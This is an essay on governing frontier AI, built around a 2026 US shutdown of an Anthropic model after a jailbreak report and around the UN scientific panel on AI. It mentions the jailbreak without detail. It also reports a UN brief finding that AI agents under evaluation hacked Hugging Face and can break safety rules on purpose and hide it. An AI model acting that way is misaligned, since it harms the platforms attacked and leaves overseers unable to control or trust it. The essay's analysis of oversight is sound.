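# Governing bodies for advanced AI: who assesses, who decides, who is heard and who can appeal

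## Four jobs: assessing, deciding, including and reviewing

Governing bodies for advanced AI assess what powerful AI systems can do and decide what their developers may do with them. Some exist, but many are only proposals. They include scientific panels, regulators, treaty organisations, industry-funded standards bodies, company boards and citizens' assemblies. Most debate about them concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because each new one may be able to do things that no earlier model could.

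Governing advanced AI involves four jobs, whatever form the governing body takes. Assessing means finding out what a system can do, how likely it is to cause harm and how sure anyone can be about either. Deciding means making the binding choice to permit, delay, restrict or ban a system. Including means hearing people other than the assessors and the deciders. Reviewing means re-examining a decision after someone has objected, with some power to undo it. One office can hold several of these jobs, and a job can also go undone. Both happened in the United States in June 2026, when the government announced a voluntary scheme for vetting new models, forced two models off the market and held back a third.

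### The United States in June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, consults other officials and then determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer that takes part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and helps to choose those partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence for new models and creates no right that anyone could enforce in court.

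So the order assigned assessment to the NSA and, on paper, made a decision unnecessary. The government already had a technical unit for this work, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. CAISI tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release, under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The order left CAISI's role vague, and Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) noted that it gave no specifics on safety testing. Later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that one official both sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside to catch an error. It proposed using federally funded research centres as assessors and leaving final authorisation to government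 agencies.

The public record mostly shows companies being heard. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, worked with several departments on the approach. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the industry had worried about a longer access window in the draft and that OpenAI supported the order. It also reported that press accounts attributed opposition to Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. In a post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied conducting oversight of AI models, saying such overreach would chill free speech and innovation.

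Ten days later the Commerce Department effectively shut down two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defending software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said that officials knew the release date and did not object.

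On the evening of 11 June Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and its main cloud provider, called administration officials about a report by its own researchers. The researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round its safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic says they gave it 90 minutes at 1 pm on 12 June. The letter, which arrived at 5:21 pm, barred access by any foreign national without a licence, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

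Amazon's researchers had assessed the risk in the sense that they produced the report, but there is little on record about any other assessment. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. He told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", as S&P Global (2026) reported. When a member pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment was CAISI's job. That answer leaves open whether CAISI had examined Amazon's technique before the letter went out and, if so, what it had concluded.

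Who made the decision is clearer, though not entirely. The letter came from the Commerce Department, but Axios reports that much of the scramble behind it took place inside the White House. Kessler confirmed that no interagency review took place and said that none was necessary. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but they need not approve an "is informed" letter, which is a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China, but never one this broad. The companies that phoned were heard in some way, and so was Anthropic. The published accounts don't mention any hearing for the customers or the allied governments that lost access.

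*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares the two sides' conflicting accounts of what happened. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled a cyber weapon to operate, and described the export control as a last resort against a company that had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the jailbreak a narrow trick that turned up a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist with whom Anthropic shared the Amazon report, told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. The public evidence better supports Anthropic's account, but the government published no evidence in June, so the comparison is one-sided.

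Review was the weakest of the four jobs. The order took effect at once, without public notice or comment, so any challenge could only come afterwards. The central legal doubt in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is whether a person who types a prompt and reads the reply has received an export. The export rules cover the "release" of technology or source code, but a Fable user never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Commerce could answer that foreign laboratories copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions. However, BIS had earlier taken the position that merely potential access to a technology does not count as release. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries but applied it to foreigners in general.

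No court settled any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic, sued on 23 June, asking a federal judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). The company dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the plaintiff's law firm. Even if the case had reached a ruling, it might have achieved little. Moloney (2025) describes the bureau's decisions to blacklist foreign firms as having little transparency and limited judicial review.

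On 26 June the government turned to OpenAI, this time with a request. OpenAI announced that it would release its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, first to a small group of trusted partners, as the government had asked, but said such a process should not become the long-term default. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) put the group at roughly 20 customers, each approved by the administration. OpenAI judged that Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold. Federal agencies were also evaluating the model, although the framework from the 2 June order was still unfinished. Because the government had not ordered OpenAI to limit the release, a court had no order to set aside. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained of "No law. No process. No oversight." Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI released Sol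 to the general public on 9 July, after the administration approved it.

Also on 26 June, officials restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. On 30 June they lifted the export controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) noted that Mythos 5 remained limited to US organisations with federal approval. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also causes more harmless coding requests to be refused. Researchers at CAISI, the first technical body in this sequence of events, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards whose supposed failure had justified the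 ban. CyberScoop quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The word "approve" seems inconsistent with the order, which disclaims licensing.

The resulting voluntary framework is hard to examine. Officials finished it around the start of August but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Developers of open-source models were largely left out, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A nonprofit sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Kessler told Congress that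 companies now know what tools BIS can use if they stay outside the voluntary route.

Hardly anyone involved argued that the government should have no say. Anthropic's statement of 12 June accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process with clear rules, based on technical facts. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, likewise criticizes the lack of a standard way to evaluate models and the lack of proportionate remedies. The dispute is about how to arrange the four jobs, and discussing it requires a few defined terms.

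### Terms for the four jobs

A technical assessment is a finding about what an AI system can do, how likely a harm is and how sure the assessors are. CAISI's tests of Fable's safeguards produced one. A policy decision is a binding choice, such as to permit, delay, restrict or ban, made by weighing harms against benefits. The letter of 12 June is an example. A technical body is a council, panel or institute of experts that produces technical assessments, whether or not it can also make policy decisions. A policy body is the regulator, council of states or minister that makes the policy decision. CAISI and the UK's AISI are AI security institutes, a type of technical body. These institutes are government units that test advanced models, usually without power to stop a release.

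Inclusion can mean a phone call, as it did for Amazon, or a formal seat. In a multi-stakeholder body, companies, civil society, academics or affected groups hold seats, sometimes beside governments. Affected communities are the people who bear the effects of AI systems without building, buying or regulating them. Legion LegalTech, by contrast, was a customer that lost a tool it had paid for and could hire lawyers. A hospital patient whose records depend on software that an AI model can break into is affected, but has bought nothing from Anthropic and probably does not know that a decision is pending. A citizens' assembly is one way to reach such people. Organisers choose a group by lot to mirror a population, and the members hear evidence, deliberate, and then recommend or decide.

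In a merits review, the reviewer may replace the original decision with its own. A procedural review covers only whether the decision was lawful and properly made. A merits reviewer in June could have read the Amazon report, compared Fable 5 with its rivals and put the model back online. Legion sued for something narrower, a ruling that Commerce lacked the legal power it claimed. A judge could have ruled either way on that, whether or not they believed Fable 5 was dangerous.

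A self-regulatory organisation is a private body, funded by an industry, that sets and enforces rules on that industry under government supervision. Capture occurs when a body's judgement is bent towards the interests of those it oversees or those who appoint it. People usually mean capture by those overseen, as in Stan's complaint that a secret framework favours the big firms that have read it. Capture by those who appoint is also suspected here, though neither suspicion has been proved. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a blacklisting when the letter came, and Rozenshtein records the view that the export control continued a campaign to punish the company.

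### The Red Book and its critics

The standard statement of the idea that assessing and deciding are separate jobs is *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, which a committee of the US National Research Council published in 1983. Regulators call it the Red Book. It followed a series of disputes about cancer-causing chemicals, in which critics accused agencies of distorting the science to fit the policy they wanted.

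The committee distinguished risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment has four steps. Scientists ask whether a substance causes harm (hazard identification), how the harm grows with the dose (dose-response assessment), and how many people are exposed to it and at what doses (exposure assessment). They then combine the answers into an overall estimate with its uncertainties (risk characterisation). Risk management is deciding what to do about the result, and here the agency also considers cost, feasibility, and social and political concerns. For an AI model, assessors would ask roughly whether it can find and exploit software flaws, how much more an attacker achieves with it than without it, and how many attackers could get hold of it, and would then combine the answers into an overall estimate. The parallel is loose, because attackers look for ways round the safety rules and chemicals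 don't.

The Red Book advised against moving assessment out of the regulatory agencies into a separate body, although people often cite it in favour of separate institutions. It argued that the main problem was sparse and uncertain science, which reorganisation would not fix. It recommended that agencies keep a clear conceptual distinction between assessment and policy choice, and write the assessment down before choosing a policy.

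The standard objection is that assessing cannot be separated from deciding, because assessment already involves value judgements. The philosopher Richard Rudner made the general argument in 1953. No hypothesis is ever certain, so a scientist who accepts one has judged that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. The Red Book committee conceded much of this. Where data are lacking, assessors must choose among plausible assumptions, such as whether tumours in rats predict tumours in people, and the committee acknowledged that these choices have policy consequences.

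The June episode shows both halves of the objection. One concerns the choice of tests. The order's classified benchmarks measure cyber abilities, so a model that was unremarkable at hacking but alarming in biology would fall below the threshold. The decision to test for one danger and not the other is not a scientific finding. After the shutdown, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its first criterion is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond tools that are already widely available. The Amazon technique scores low on that criterion because weaker models could do the same. An assessor who asked how much damage an attacker could do in absolute terms might score it higher, and neither criterion is wrong.

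The other half concerns safety margins. Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests which look harmful. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably innocent, with a much wider margin than in any earlier launch. It accepted that this would annoy users so that it could release the model's other capabilities widely. Choosing this technical setting was a policy decision because it meant weighing harms against benefits, but few outsiders would think to ask about it.

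The objection shows that experts cannot supply pure facts, but it is a weaker argument against dividing the work between technical and policy bodies. A technical body can publish the tests it chose and the margins it applied, and a policy body can set both in advance. A numerical example best shows what goes wrong when nobody does this.

### Why one estimate can support opposite decisions

Suppose experts put the probability that a new model is dangerous at *p*, and a policy body must either release it or withhold it. Withholding a model that is in fact safe costs C, in lost medicines, lost defences, lost income and so on. Releasing a model that is in fact dangerous costs L. The two correct choices cost nothing. Then

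- the expected cost of withholding is (1 − *p*) × C, and
- the expected cost of releasing is *p* × L.

Withholding is better when *p* × L is greater than (1 − *p*) × C, which rearranges to

*p* > C/(C + L).

Let C be 1. If a policy body thinks a dangerous release would be 99 times as bad as a needless delay, L is 99 and the line falls at 1/100, or 1%. If it thinks the release would be 19 times as bad, the line falls at 1/20, or 5%. Suppose the experts report a 3% chance that the release is dangerous. For the first body, the expected harm is 2.97 from releasing and 0.97 from withholding, so it withholds. For the second, the expected harm is 0.57 from releasing and 0.97 from withholding, so it releases. Both bodies accept the experts' estimate and have done the arithmetic correctly.

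The experts supply *p* and the policy body supplies C and L. A technical assessment settles a dispute about release only when its estimate falls outside the range between the two bodies' thresholds. If further testing narrowed the estimate to between 2% and 4%, they would still disagree, because both figures lie between their thresholds. If the experts had said 0.5% or 8%, the two bodies would have agreed despite their different values.

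The example also shows how an assessor can covertly take over the decision. Suppose the experts privately share the first body's values but report to the second. They believe the probability is 3%, fear that this is too low to make the second body withhold, and write 6% "to be on the safe side". The second body then withholds, in effect acting on values it does not hold. A safety margin has the same effect, but openly if it is disclosed. Anthropic's classifiers can be read as applying the same rule to single requests, blocking each one whose probability of harm exceeds some threshold, and a wider safety margin means a lower threshold.

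The model is crude in several ways. L is partly factual, since experts can say a good deal about what a successful attack on a power grid would do, even if they have no special authority on how much to care. Real choices also have more than two options. A preview for 20 customers gives up some of the benefit and avoids some of the danger, and a new filter lowers *p* but causes a modest number of false alarms. And C and L are single numbers only if someone has added up losses that fall on different people. In June the losses from withholding fell on users worldwide and on Anthropic's foreign employees, while those from a dangerous release would have fallen on whoever ran vulnerable software. Whoever adds up these losses needs to hear from both groups first, which is the best reason for treating inclusion as a separate job.

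There are five views on who should do these jobs. Some people want scientists to report and governments to decide, as at the United Nations. A second group wants a public regulator with a separate technical arm, and a third wants a treaty organisation whose technical body can itself decide. A fourth wants an industry-funded standards body like FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. A fifth would rely on the AI companies' own boards, trusts and outside evaluators. Any of these arrangements could also give the public and affected communities a say. These groups disagree about whether governments act on independent expert advice, whether it matters who pays and appoints the assessors, whether participation changes decisions, and whether appeals correct mistakes.

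## Scientists report and governments decide: the United Nations model

At the United Nations, a panel of 40 scientists and other experts reports on what researchers know about AI, and governments, meeting separately, decide what to do about it, if anything. The panel cannot approve or ban a model, and it is not allowed to advise a government to do so. Its supporters regard this lack of power as its main strength.

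### The case for a panel that cannot decide

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found in its preliminary report that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The United States holds an estimated 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China another 15%. Governments almost anywhere else have to rely on what the companies tell them, or on a foreign government's tests if that government shares them. A public report by independent scientists gives all governments the same starting point. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made this argument when the General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, saying it would let all states engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technical capacity (Euronews, 2026).

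Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, defends the split as a protection for the science. At the launch of the report on 1 July, according to the UN's automatic transcript, he distinguished truth from preferences and said that truth gets distorted when the two mix. If the panel made recommendations, he argued, its work would become politicised. It is easy to see why by imagining the opposite rule. Suppose a finding that a model was dangerous automatically triggered a ban. The developer, its home government and its competitors would all have reason to fight over the wording of the finding and over who sat on the panel. With no ban attached, they have less to gain. (The split doesn't remove every temptation. Experts who care strongly about the outcome can still write 6% when they believe 3%.)

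Rival states can also accept such a panel more easily, because they give up nothing by listening to it. The panel may help them estimate *p*, the probability that a model is dangerous, but each government still judges for itself how much harm a needless delay or a dangerous release would do. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who is the other co-chair, said this restraint makes the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. The members include people from the United States and China, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. Ressa said they had looked at the same evidence and "arrived at the same place", and that national differences had not been the hardest part. This is the best evidence for the model so far, but it is limited, because the members serve in a personal capacity and their agreement commits no government to anything.

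### How the panel works

In the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 declaration on technology, states agreed to create the panel. They then negotiated the details for almost a year. The UN General Assembly set these out in the four-page resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

The panel synthesises and analyses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, but does not test models itself. It must give the Assembly one summary report a year and can add shorter thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. The summary report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may tell governments that independent testing of AI is scarce, but not that they should set up a testing agency. Its remit excludes military AI, so the preliminary report leaves out autonomous weapons and the military aspects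 of chemical and biological misuse.

The Secretary-General published criteria for panel members and an open call, which drew more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The UN's digital office and two UN agencies, one for telecommunications and one for education and science, reviewed the candidates, as Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote* reports. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 names, weighing expertise against balance between regions, disciplines and sexes, and giving "due consideration" to governments' nominations. The General Assembly appointed them for three years, until February 2029. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN employees may not serve. China, Germany and the United States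 each have the maximum of two members.

Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality, and must continue to do so as members. They don't have to give up these interests, so an employee of an AI company can serve. As UN "experts on mission", members promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and can form working groups and consult outside experts.

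The panel's co-chairs can brief the General Assembly on the findings up to twice a year, and they present the annual report to governments at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution created. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Companies, civil society groups and academics attend alongside governments, and the Dialogue is the model's main way of including them. Two ambassadors chair each session and write a summary of it. The Dialogue cannot bind anyone, so policy decisions stay with national governments. There is no appeal against the panel's findings. A government that thinks a finding is wrong can object in the Assembly, but any correction would have to wait for the next report.

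The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. When it came to appointing the panel's members, the United States asked for a recorded vote, arguing that the panel overreached the UN's mandate. According to the UN's account of the meeting, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions. Uruguay, speaking for the main bloc of developing countries and China, regretted that a vote had been held. This gives mixed support to the claim that rival states can accept a powerless panel. No state blocked the rules, but the United States, which has three quarters of the leading computing power, voted against the members, two of whom are US nationals.

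### What the panel has produced

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. Ressa said the writing took about a month and a half and that the figures ran through May. The report covers seven areas, from AI science and the economy to human rights and child safety.

The panel's main finding is that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. According to one study it cites, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, but found that most operate at company level and that their effects are rarely measured.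 Governments therefore face what the panel calls an "evidence dilemma", in which they need evidence before they act, but by the time it arrives, acting may be too late.

The panel also listed questions it could not answer with confidence, including whether AI's gains on single tasks will add up across an economy, how AI will affect jobs, and how much it raises the risk that someone will deliberately start a pandemic. This list is useful to a policy body, which needs to know how sure the assessors are.

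The report expresses a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. Ressa described it as the floor of the members' concern, not the ceiling, because the most contested claims needed the most evidence and negotiation. This makes the findings hard to dismiss. But a report limited to common ground doesn't show what the most worried competent experts think or why the others disagree with them, which a government that fears rare catastrophes wants to know.

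The launch came the morning after the US government lifted its export controls on Claude Fable 5. A reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to analyse models before release. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the panel's role. Ressa added that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", where states would take part.

### Geneva in July

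More than 3,000 people came to the first Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The panel had an hour on the first morning to present its report, as the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) shows. Guterres set out four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, according to the news service of IISD, a sustainable-development institute.

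In their September summary, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who chaired the meeting, described four areas of "emerging convergence". According to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the first two are that AI holds great promise if countries weigh its risks and build capacity, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern it. CADE's list of recurring themes is similar. It covers bridging divides, building capacity, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating internationally, but not testing models before release.

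To judge from these accounts, governments took up the panel's findings on inequality more readily than its findings on control. This is unsurprising, since most of the 163 delegations came from countries that build no frontier models and worry about being left out. But governments prescribed little, and the co-chairs recorded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

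### The September brief

The panel's next publication was a narrower brief on a single incident. Between May and July, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was evaluating hacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. The panel issued an unedited advance version of the brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York.

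The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the argument. Researchers had long warned that humans could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal and an environment that allowed it to. Bengio said that all three had now come together in a real system outside a laboratory. The panel concluded that somebody had neglected basic cybersecurity and, more seriously, that agents trained by today's methods can come to pursue their own aims, break safety rules on purpose and hide what they have done. If so, stronger security may not be enough, because a capable agent can understand a safeguard and plan around it.

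The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either. This is close to a model technical assessment because it covers a particular event, separates what happened from what might happen later, and leaves the choice of response to others. It also appeared about two months after the incident, which is fast for the UN. However, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

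### New York in 2027

The ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Their task is harder this time because they must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings" about which areas of international AI governance come first. The outcome will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has announced that its first comprehensive report will also appear in 2027.

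At that review, the General Assembly may also decide whether the panel's terms of reference continue. The panel will therefore publish its first full report a few months before the governments that read it can end or rewrite its mandate. There is no sign that this has softened any finding, but it gives governments a way to put pressure on the panel, which a promise not to take instructions does not remove.

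### A second report outside the UN

In November 2023, before the UN panel existed, the UK government commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI at a summit at Bletchley Park, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. Bengio led that work too. An interim version came out in May 2024, and later editions are titled *International AI Safety Report*. Like the UN panel, the report synthesises existing research and does not set policy, but its scope is much narrower, covering only the risks of general-purpose AI.

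Governments played a modest part in the interim version. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN commented on drafts and could record dissent, but the chair had full editorial control. The Irish representative dissented, objecting that the tone was "excessively negative". The countries involved were mostly rich, and the writers could not use classified or proprietary data. These details come from *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published while states were still negotiating the Compact.

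Pouget and Dennis's group argued that no single process could do everything governments wanted. A report that includes every country will be slow because it has more people to satisfy and more subjects to cover. A report that relies on peer-reviewed research will miss the newest results, many of which AI companies do not publish. The group therefore proposed two tracks.

One proposal would divide the scientific assessment of AI into two separate tracks. The UN would run the slower track, which is meant to provide legitimacy. It would follow the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where scientists write the full report and representatives of 195 states approve the summary line by line, in a cycle that takes five to seven years. The political benefit is that a government will find it harder to disown a text after arguing over every sentence and approving it. On the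 faster track, independent academics would publish at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI, and governments would do little more than endorse the list of questions. The candidates to host this track were the network of AI security institutes, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich states, and the International Science Council. None of them scored well on every criterion. The two tracks would stay formally separate so that a diplomatic quarrel in one could not delay the other.

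Pouget and colleagues warned against a purely scientist-led process at the UN, which they thought might dilute the discussion of AI's risks and still fail to win the legitimacy that comes from involving every state. The UN then set up a very similar process, in which governments appoint the members but have no part in drafting the annual report. As a result, there are now two fast tracks, both with Bengio in a leading role, but there is no slow track.

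The negotiations help to explain why. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have some say over how the panel ran and more influence over nominations, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested an intermediate design, with a council of 40 states above a committee of 15 to 20 experts who had no direct ties to industry or government. Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent to the annual report, but changing the text or approving the final version would take a two-thirds majority. This design would have given governments a stake in the report without a seven-year wait, but it would also have allowed 27 of the 40 governments to rewrite a scientific finding.

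The Carnegie group's warning has so far proved half right. The preliminary report covers topics from crop yields to AI companions, which leaves less room for the dangers of frontier models. But the September brief shows that a UN panel can still be specific about those dangers when it chooses. The warning about legitimacy looks stronger, because the 117 votes endorsed 40 people and no government has agreed to any finding.

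The faster track does seem to inform the slower one, as the Carnegie group hoped. When Bengio discussed the 2026 edition of the safety report in February, he highlighted the rapid rise of autonomous agents, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). Five months later, agents were a main theme of the UN report, which also cites the safety report for the evidence dilemma. Because the two reports share a leader and much of their evidence, they are not independent checks on each other, and a warning that appears in both is somewhat weaker evidence than two independent warnings would be.

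### Objections and replies

Critics suspect that governments and companies influence the panel's membership. Governments can nominate candidates, and because the membership is balanced by region, the 40 members are not simply the 40 strongest scientists. But a broad membership is useful for studying AI's effects on the whole world. The preliminary report describes machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A panel chosen only for its knowledge of frontier models might well have missed this error.

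The worry about companies is harder to answer. Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* criticized the report for naming the panel's own donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or explaining how the panel manages their influence. It also asked whether states filter the panel's findings. The September press release says the findings need no UN approval, and the resolution includes no step for governments to approve or reject them. The complaint about donors still stands. States never agreed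 on rules of procedure for the panel, whereas the IPCC has detailed rules on conflicts of interest and on preparing reports.

Others find the reports too general to act on. The preliminary report would not have helped an official decide whether to withdraw Fable 5 in June, even if it had come out in time, because it gives no estimate of *p* for any particular model. The panel's defenders can reply that this is work for AI security institutes, and that a synthesis of research serves slower decisions, such as whether to fund one. That is fair, but it means that a panel of this kind can inform only a government's general policy on frontier models, and somebody else has to supply the assessment on which a release decision depends.

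The ban on prescribing is also less strict than it sounds. In one passage the panel calls a United Nations platform a "promising option" for hosting talks between AI developers, states and scientists. This reads as a mild recommendation, and it favours the organisation that houses the panel.

A deeper objection is that the definitions themselves are political. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares four official definitions of an AI system. In 2019 the OECD described a machine-based system that works towards "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases. The EU's AI Act of 2024 restored the idea of design. The UN panel removed it again, along with any mention of objectives, and described systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio argues that such wording presents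 autonomy as a natural property of machines and hides the people who chose to build them that way. Policy based on it would focus on what the system might do and overlook who is responsible.

In the panel's defence, the people who build AI do appear elsewhere in the report, which, as Salvaggio acknowledges, calls design and deployment decisions the primary drivers of harm. Bengio also said at the launch that AI was no "God-given thing", since humans develop it under rules and incentives that societies can change. So the panel hardly denies human responsibility, and Salvaggio's fear that the definition will shape policy for years is still only a prediction. But he is right that somebody had to choose the wording and that the choice was not purely scientific. The Red Book committee met the same difficulty with its assumptions about rats and people. Bengio's "clean separation" between science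 and policy is an aspiration, and the panel would be easier to trust if it explained choices like this one.

Resolution 79/325 does not oblige governments to respond to the panel. A reporter from Canada's public broadcaster asked what the co-chairs would do if governments and companies ignored them. Ressa, speaking for herself, said that journalists would then have to take the facts to citizens. Guterres answered, "We can no longer say we did not know." Both answers rely on embarrassment, which works best on governments that face voters and a free press.

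Governments could be required to reply to the panel's reports in writing, stating which findings they accept and what they intend to do about them. The panel would still not be a decision-maker, because each government would remain free to do nothing. Even this mild duty would reduce the acceptability that justifies the model, since the United States voted against the members of a panel that requires no reply at all. The IPCC's record since 1988 offers evidence on whether governments act on such reports without being obliged to.

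## A public regulator with a separate technical arm

The UN panel leaves binding decisions to national governments, but few governments have an office with the power to make them. A public regulator would fill that gap. It could demand information from AI companies, restrict their models and fine them, and it would get its technical findings from a separate unit of experts. The European Union already has something close to this. British MPs want similar powers for their government, and in the United States a law professor and two leading AI companies have proposed designs.

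### The case for legal powers

The UK's AISI can test a new model only if the developer agrees. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, explains that under this voluntary arrangement a developer need not give access before release, disclose an incident, or act when AISI thinks a model is less safe than the company does. The last gap is the most serious, because an outside assessor is most useful when it disagrees with the company.

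In a House of Lords exchange in June, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said that AISI had found ways round Claude Fable 5's safeguards. AISI had no power under British law to act on such a finding. When Washington forced the model off the market, a minister could say only that Britain was in touch with the US government and monitoring the situation.

Another argument is that a company's incentives differ from the public's even when the company is honest and well informed. Suppose again that a dangerous release would do society 99 times as much harm as a needless delay, so society should hold a model back if the risk that it is dangerous exceeds 1%. If the company would bear all the harm from a delay but only a fifth of the harm from a dangerous release, its own threshold is 1/(1 + 19.8), or nearly 5%. At an estimated risk of 3%, the company would release a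 model that society should hold back. Making companies pay for the harm they cause would narrow the gap, but no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

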